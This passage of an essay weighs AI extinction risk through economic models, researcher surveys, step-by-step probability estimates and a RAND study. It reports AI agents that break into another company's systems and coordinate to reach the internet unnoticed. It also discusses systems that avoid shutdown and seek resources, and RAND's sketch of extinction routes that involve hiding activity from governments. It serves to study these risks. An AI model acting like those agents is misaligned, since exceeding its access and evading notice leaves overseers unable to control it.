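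Nordhaus was right to reject the infinite answer, at least where the worst outcome is the death of everyone now alive. At 10 million dollars a life, that loss comes to 80,000 trillion dollars, which is finite. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds. Most of the expected harm may come from the extreme outcomes for which there is the least data, and an analyst who assumes a thin tail will miss it. The prospect of learning and correcting mistakes is also less reassuring for a disaster that could happen suddenly, such as the release of an engineered virus, than for one that develops over decades.

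### Whether this puzzle applies to AI

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, from September 2026, objects that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". The article argues that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity, and that probability should decide the matter. It responds in part to an essay published that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article cites the Manhattan Project physicists as a better example because they calculated, before any bomb was tested, whether one could ignite the atmosphere.

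The complaint is fair if the calculation includes Bostrom's future generations. At 10 million dollars a life, a 1 in a billion chance of losing 10^16 lives has an expected cost of 100 trillion dollars, roughly the world's yearly economic output. If only people now alive count, the same risk has an expected cost of 80 million dollars, and many precautions would be too expensive. The number of future lives therefore does more than the mention of extinction to make almost any cost look tolerable.

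The physicists are also a less reassuring example than the article suggests, because they went ahead with the Trinity test without having measured how readily nitrogen fuses. But they could assess the danger using an established theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an advanced AI system will do, so demanding the same kind of proof before taking precautions could mean acting too late.

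People who worry about AI can also reply that their argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, so Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison if their estimates are roughly right. Many of those estimates are 1 per cent or higher, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who rejects fanaticism, ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 and gives no weight to future generations would still have to take such a risk seriously.

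But a high estimate of the danger doesn't show that any particular precaution would reduce it. A law might lower a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, have no effect, or raise the risk by moving the work to a less careful country. The puzzle about tiny probabilities applies again if the law's supporters can claim only a 1 in 100 million chance that it will prevent extinction. If they have good evidence that it would lower the risk by a percentage point, they can make their case by counting only people alive today.

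## How much extinction risk economic benefits could justify

Counting only people alive today can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that a large risk of extinction is worth taking. If AI made everybody far richer or doubled their lifespans, the gains would go to the people who face the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much risk such gains could justify. His answers range from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending on assumptions that economists have little evidence to settle.

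### Forty years of growth for a one in three chance of extinction

Jones supposed that advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with the usual American rate of about 2 per cent, and that each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. He called his figures for the risk "completely made up" and chose the growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In his model, a society decides how many years to use the AI, then stops and keeps the income it has reached.

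To decide whether one more year is worthwhile, we need to measure the risk and the gain in the same unit. The American value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. For somebody with 40 years left, that is 250,000 dollars per year of life, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent, so the society should start using it.

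It should not continue forever, because an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, while staying alive matters as much as ever. A year of life therefore becomes worth more and more years of consumption. The society should stop when it is worth ten, since a 1 per cent risk then costs exactly the 10 per cent that the AI adds. In symbols, the stopping point is where

v = g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

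How long this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. Going from 6 to 10 therefore requires a 55-fold increase (2.718 to the power of 4), which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth a year. With a 1 per cent annual risk over those 40 years, the best policy in this model has about a one in three chance of ending in extinction.

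Population size cancels out of the calculation because everybody shares the same gain and the same risk. The rate at which people discount the future also cancels out.

In the model, using the AI is only slightly better than never using it, so small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. Wellbeing rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67 per cent, so expected wellbeing is 6.7, only 12 per cent higher than without the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the risk in the first year is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, while growth adds only 10 per cent, so the society should never start. It should also never start if the risk stays at 1 per cent but the AI produces growth of only 5 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent, the best period of use is less than seven years, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI to within half a percentage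 point.

### When extra income stops mattering

Under logarithmic utility, if AI could make everybody infinitely rich, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, which Jones found unappealing. Economists more often assume that extra income loses its value faster than this. They measure how fast with a number, γ, which plays the same role as η in Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1. At a γ of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it, so even infinite wealth would raise their wellbeing by only a sixth.

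With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best period of use falls from 40 years to four and a half. Over that period, consumption rises by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. With a γ of 3, the best period is about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

Jones also considered a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction that the benefits would justify, assuming that without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

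| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first row differs so much from the other two because it depends on how much people would enjoy being dozens of times richer than the average American. Very few people have ever been that rich, so there is little evidence about it. The value of a statistical life doesn't help much either, because economists derive it from choices about small risks, such as how much more pay workers want for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If that value is $10 million, few people would accept a one in three chance of dying tomorrow for a third of it.

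### Longer lives

If γ is 2 or more, money cannot justify an extinction risk much above 5 per cent, but longer lives can. With longer lives, the gain and the possible loss are both years of life, and extra years are not worth less to people who are already rich.

A short calculation explains most of the increase in the table. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and 1 per cent of them die each year, the value of a future year falls by 2 per cent annually, and all future years together are worth about 50 present years (1/0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to 67 (1/0.015). Fifty is 75 per cent of 67, so a 25 per cent chance of extinction would cancel the gain.

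This assumes that death rates would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve them in 50 years anyway, AI only brings the gain forward, and by the same method the acceptable risk falls from 25 to about 16 per cent. It would fall further if safer, more specialized AI systems could make the same medical discoveries.

Nick Bostrom, known for arguing that the loss of future generations makes extinction so bad, has also examined what is best for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The condition is ageing. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence could keep everybody's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live about 1,400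 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is based on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it would not reduce their life expectancy. He therefore also tests versions in which people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. That limit is still very high, and it depends on a treatment for ageing that nobody has invented. If the treatment took 30 years to arrive, many of the people who accepted the risk would die before they could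 benefit.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing this view overall, and that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the research, but it means nobody should quote the 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk.

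### Whether to wait

So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching, but waiting may be better if safety research is making progress. In Bostrom's model, a person has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying of something else during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while research lowers the risk from AI by about that much a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and people don't discount the future, they should launch at once when the risk starts at 5 per cent. They should wait about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

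Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is often just after developers have built a superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. This requires that the developers can contain the system and that they hold it back while competitors catch up. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion about technologies whose harms are uncertain. In its model, society learns about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The published version finds that society should adopt a more productive technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. The technology would then do more harm if it turned out to be dangerous, so there is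 more to gain from finding out first.

Gradual adoption works best when early harms are small enough to survive. When the risk is extinction, delay helps only if smaller accidents or laboratory tests warn of the larger danger.

Companies may not wait as long as society should, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that rules applying equally to every sector would help but generally not be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

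### Who gains and who decides

The same risk can be worth taking for one person and not for another. With a γ of 2, somebody who consumes half the American average should accept any yearly extinction risk below 4 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. For somebody who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom adds that old or ill people have more reason to want an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one. Governments that give extra weight to the worst off might therefore accept more risk.

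But this assumes that the poor and the sick receive the benefits. In Jones's model, everybody has the same growth rate. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the new income, poorer people face the same risk as everyone else for a small share of the gain. A government could tax the companies and distribute the money, but the money would have to reach other countries, because most of the people exposed to the risk live in countries without a leading AI company.

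The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses to risk their own life, but a company that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of 8 billion people. Bostrom could answer that not launching it also affects people who haven't agreed, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that AI might cure. That is a good reason to give their interests weight, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone, because most people think it is worse to kill somebody than to fail to save them.

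Decision-makers may also judge the gamble by their own interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish decision-makers would accept higher ones. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, because they would encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

Jones acknowledges another reason to set the limit on acceptable risk lower. His model treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, even if they give no weight to the number of lives that might follow.

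### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks what share of income should go towards making it safer. If s is that share, the best amount satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η now stands for the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones sets δ at 1 per cent and η at 0.01, which is a cautious figure. He sets V at 180, which is 10 million dollars divided by average American consumption of 56,000 dollars. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

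Jones's fuller model produces much larger numbers. It assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of this risk, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate a quarter of it. In this baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, without counting any future generations.

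In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happened when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if the baseline risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if people could eliminate only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

The large results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. He calculates that, at 10 million dollars a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. American GDP is about 85,000 dollars per person, so that is roughly 12 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Yet in the baseline case, people spend 15.8 per cent a year to remove only a third of the risk. The model seems to include the safety benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost reduces the best amount of spending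 in the baseline case to zero, and would lower the simulated average too. The 1.8 per cent makes more sense as a share of one year's income, or 0.18 per cent a year if spread over the decade.

The corrected result depends on the assumption that removing a quarter of a percentage point of risk costs a whole year's GDP. Nobody knows the real cost, so the correction doesn't show that safety work is a waste of money. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent. But he doesn't claim that this was the right amount, and people had better reason to believe that staying at home would protect them than we have to believe that AI safety work will.

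### The case for cheaper precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of water for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

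Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package would prevent about 181,500 expected American deaths (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million). At 7 million dollars per death, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, preventing them is worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, this benefit is worth 646 billion dollars, well above the package's cost. About 517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to future generations or other countries.

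Shulman and Thornley consider this a better basis for government policy than Bostrom's appeal to future lives, which could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept those sacrifices, but people who care about the distant future can still persuade others to pay to protect it. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

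The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley call plausible but don't fully defend. If the actual reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would cost more than it was worth on these assumptions. In Jones's baseline case, spending 400 billion dollars would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points.

The pandemic measures, which make up most of the cost, have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and pandemics that severe have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the measures are expected to cost.

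AI safety has no comparable record, but Shulman and Thornley allow at most 10 billion dollars for it. By their valuation, spending that much would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by just 1 in 65,000. Many people who doubt that AI is very dangerous could accept a precaution this cheap. The same reasoning would not justify a ban on advanced AI, because the lost income and medicines could be worth far more than 10 billion dollars.

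### Why a greater danger may lead to less prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can invest less in safety as they become more worried about extinction, because people who doubt that there will be a future have less reason to invest in it.

Their model separates a person's own risk of death from the risk that everybody dies. People who care about their descendants have a reason to save even if they might die young, because their children can benefit. But extinction would kill the children too. In a family whose births replace its deaths, the extinction risk is the only reason in the model to discount the future. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 61 per cent of its value, and at 5 per cent a year it keeps only about 8 per cent. An expensive safety project whose benefits take decades to arrive therefore becomes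 less attractive as the danger grows.

In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher risk usually leads to more spending, even after the cost is corrected, because a given effort prevents more deaths when the danger is greater. The results differ because Jones assumes one period of danger followed by safety, while Growiec and Prettner assume the same risk every year. David Thorstad similarly showed that a high, lasting risk makes it less valuable to survive any one century. The paradox therefore mainly affects slow projects against a permanent danger, and applies much less to precautions that would take effect before a single risky launch.

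## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be

Charles Jones had to make up the 1 per cent yearly risk in his model of AI because he could not get a better number from accident records. To estimate the risk, researchers either ask people who know the field or break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each. In the latest large survey, the median estimate among AI researchers was 10 per cent, and some people who work on AI safety give higher figures. Critics doubt that anybody can put a meaningful percentage on such an event.

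### How AI could cause a catastrophe

People could misuse an AI system, for example to help design a deadly virus. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues a goal they didn't intend and stops them from correcting it. Competition could also lead to disaster if rival companies or armies hand decisions to unsafe systems for fear of falling behind. Automated weapons might then turn a small clash into a war before anybody could step in.

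People could lose control of an AI system even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may have a better chance of reaching its goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Whatever its goal, it might therefore seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, though not every capable system necessarily will. People could also lose control gradually, by delegating more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

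Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step on a route to AI catastrophe is not evidence for the whole route. A claim that AI would cause extinction needs the most explanation, because people live all over the world, would try to stop the disaster, and could adapt to much of the damage.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the results of the latest survey. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

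The project writes to everybody it can reach who has recently published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply. The project also pays respondents and sends reminders. It invited about 20,000 researchers to each of the last two surveys.

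| | 2023 survey | Survey published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes outcomes in which AI takes lasting control but leaves everybody alive, so 10 per cent is an estimate of existential catastrophe, and the chance of extinction alone could be much lower. The question set no time limit. Other respondents answered a version about the next hundred years, and in 2023 the median answer to every version was 5 or 10 per cent.

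The median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. In the later survey, only 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, just enough to put the median at 10. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The spread of estimates matters more than either average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

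The response rate was 10 per cent, so the results could be too high if people who fear AI were more likely to answer. But even if everyone who did not answer the latest survey would have said zero, the mean for all the researchers invited would still be nearly 2 per cent. AI Impacts also checked the 2023 answers of people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's.

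People who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as people who had studied it. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, but it is also a reason to doubt that the result reflects much knowledge. Some may have chosen 5 per cent because it sounds small.

The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

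A researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about other risks. In the same survey, 83 per cent of respondents said AI-generated false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent who said so of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

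The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. About a third wanted it to develop faster over the next five years, and another third wanted it to develop more slowly. Opinion may have shifted since then. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But the two surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show how many people changed their minds.

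Other studies report alarming figures because they define catastrophe much more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

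A catastrophe there meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far below the tenth of humanity that usually defines a global catastrophe. The financial threshold is lower still, because at 10 million dollars per expected death, 100 billion dollars equals 10,000 deaths.

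### Estimates from safety researchers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, publicly supported him. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

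This claim is much more alarming than the survey's median, though it sounds similar, because it covers only extinction and only ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is at least 1 per cent a year, which matches Jones's hypothetical figure.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there was about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very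 near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Researchers inside AI companies are worth listening to because they may know about systems that outsiders cannot examine. But safety researchers are not a neutral sample, since people who think the danger is tiny seldom choose a career in preventing it. Coxon denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes that easier to believe in his case, but it doesn't show that the number is right. Judging the number requires knowing which events people expect and how likely they think each one is.

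### Multiplying the steps

In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a method much like the event trees used for reactor accidents. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

The table shows how this works for loss of control during this century. The steps are simplified and the figures are invented, so neither column is Carlsmith's estimate.

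| Step, if all earlier steps have happened | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that plans and acts better than people in most fields | 80% | 80% |
| Companies and governments let it act with little supervision | 80% | 80% |
| Some systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, despite safety tests | 40% | 10% |
| Those systems try to gain power, and nobody stops them early | 50% | 20% |
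| People lose control everywhere and for good | 40% | 40% |
| **Chance of existential catastrophe** | **5.1%** | **0.5%** |

The first column gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.051. The second column changes only two steps. It lowers the third from 40 to 10 per cent, which divides the result by 4, and the fourth from 50 to 20 per cent, which divides it by a further 2.5, for a total factor of 10. An informed person could reasonably believe any of these four figures, so two people can agree on the other three steps and still differ by a factor of ten on the risk.

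To estimate the chance of extinction, we also need the chance that everybody dies if people permanently lose control. If that is 50 per cent, the results fall to 2.6 and 0.26 per cent.

Someone who thinks the two columns are equally likely to be right should use their average rather than the lower figure. That puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 2.8 per cent, more than half of the higher estimate.

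The method helps show where people disagree, but it can make a risk look smaller than it is. People rarely call a step certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give only 11 per cent. The steps are also connected. If safety tests have failed to detect a system's real goals, people will probably also find it harder to stop that system early, and an estimate of the fourth step that ignores this will be too low. The table also covers only loss of control, so the chance of a catastrophe from misuse or war has to be added.

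Reactor engineers face similar problems, but they know how often their equipment fails. Nobody has records for any of these five steps, so Carlsmith's estimate is no more reliable than the judgements that go into it, though other people can criticise it step by step.

### What 241 language models answered

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. He tested models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026, asking each one five times at every setting. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. For the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was zero to 70 per cent.

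The agreement is a reason to trust the answers less. Language models learn from text written by people, which probably includes the published surveys. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and others may have relied on them without mentioning them. If 241 people repeat a number they read in the same newspaper article, they provide one piece of evidence. Kauk himself thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

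He did find that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7 per cent for the cheapest models to about 13 per cent for the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect a better grasp of the danger, or just better recall of what worried researchers have written. But newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess, although it widened the range the model gave as possible.

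As a better test, Kauk suggests keeping published estimates out of a model's training and checking whether it still gives an estimate of 10 per cent. Even then, the model would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base its estimate.

### Whether AI could kill everybody

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in 2025 whether an AI system that tried to kill everybody could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too numerous, adaptable and spread out. The team tried to disprove this by examining whether AI could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everybody.

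The nuclear scenario supported the hypothesis. Even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less material into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found extinction by pathogens harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand would be enough for humanity to recover. But they judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI system would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

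Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get this much gas produced without governments noticing.

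The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three threats, although Vermeer stresses that causing extinction by either would be difficult. The AI system would need to make extinction its objective, control the necessary weapons or factories, hide what it was doing while persuading people to help, and keep working after society had collapsed. He thinks it would fail if it lacked any of these four, and that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

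Even a very intelligent system could not obviously kill everybody, but AI may not have to aim at extinction to cause it. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, mostly by taking over their habitats. An AI system that controlled the world's land and energy for a long time might do the same to people, without having to hunt down every survivor quickly.

RAND's study also doesn't contradict the surveys. Its team studied what is possible, not how likely it is, and left out permanent loss of control, which the survey question includes. Someone could accept all of the study's conclusions and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent.

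Other critics think that people who warn of extinction underestimate the practical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a new virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the whole model collapses if one piece is out of place, and that designing drugs would be easy if this were not so. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a system cleverer than today's could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing's argument applies well to present systems but is weaker against a system that is much better at biology than any human, though nobody can yet show how much of the difficulty intelligence alone would remove.

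### Whether the percentages mean anything

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection in the same article. She says a scientific claim has to be one that people could prove or disprove, and she compares untestable claims to religious arguments. Hubinger's estimate is very hard to test. Nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival would tell us little about whether it was right. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 would have been 90 per cent confident that humanity would survive, and someone who gave a one in a million chance would have been almost certain of it, so survival would hardly help us choose between the two estimates.

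Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, like those of nuclear war, can't be tested directly. People can test the steps that might lead to catastrophe, such as how often AI systems pass a safety test and then misbehave, and they can check forecasters' track records. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy. A good record on next year's AI systems is only a weak reason to trust a forecaster about extinction, because the questions are so different.

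Vermeer's team doubted that such percentages help policymakers. AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but defends them on other grounds. The surveys show that some people who work on AI fear extinction, which people used to deny. Governments also have to guess at the risk, because a decision to allow a technology assumes that it is safe enough, even if nobody states a number.

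Whether estimates of the risk are precise enough to be useful depends on the decision. The low-cost safety work that Shulman and Thornley propose could be worthwhile whether the risk is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. But Jones's model favours using AI at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and not at 2 per cent, and neither surveys nor estimates built from a chain of steps are nearly precise enough to distinguish between those figures.

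Vermeer also argues that because people care about AI's benefits, they shouldn't stop developing it to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. Caring about the benefits is a reason to weigh them against the danger, but it doesn't show that they outweigh it.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes how he is trying to form his own view. He says he had long worried more about climate change. In January 2025 his main argument against the idea that AI is dangerous was that AI would need to want to kill people, and it wasn't clear that AI wanted anything. He has since decided that his arguments were the kind that come to mind first and have well-known replies. One reply is that a system can act in ways that help it reach a goal, such as gathering resources, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

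Gowers stresses that he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety, without first deciding how large the danger is, because the stakes are so high. He notes that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain would be more than eight million lives. It is hard to show, however, that their work would lower the risk by anything like that much.

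### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Insider.gr, the agents broke in during a test, and the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about it. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon reported similar incidents.

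These events are evidence for some of the steps in the table. They make it much harder to doubt, as people reasonably could before 2026, that AI systems would take serious unauthorised actions outside a contrived experiment, or that many of them would work together to do it. They also show that the people in charge can fail to notice in time, which matters for the step in which somebody has to stop the systems early. The researchers who answered the survey in December 2024 did not know about these events.

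The later steps have much less support. The L.A. Times reports that the agents broke in to solve a problem, so they were apparently still working on a task people had given them, not trying to gain lasting power. They did not have to defeat a determined effort to shut them down, control factories or weapons, or survive without people to run the power stations, and nobody died. An incident like this can make loss of control more believable and still be very weak evidence about extinction, which requires several more things to go wrong.

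The agents did limited damage and their developers found out. Like the near misses of the Cold War, this outcome has two possible interpretations. It might mean that mistakes with AI will usually be small enough to correct, or only that these systems were not yet capable of doing worse.

A rough calculation shows how much the incidents might change an estimate. Suppose someone gave the third step in the table a probability of 40 per cent before the incidents, and thinks such incidents are twice as likely if AI systems tend to pursue unintended goals as if they don't. The odds on that step double from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises its probability to 57 per cent. The chance of existential catastrophe then rises from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent.

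But a warning can also make people more careful. After the incidents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke publicly or to their staff about slowing down. If new precautions lowered the probability of the fourth step from 50 to 35 per cent, the total would fall back to 5.1 per cent.

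## The limits that AI companies and governments have set

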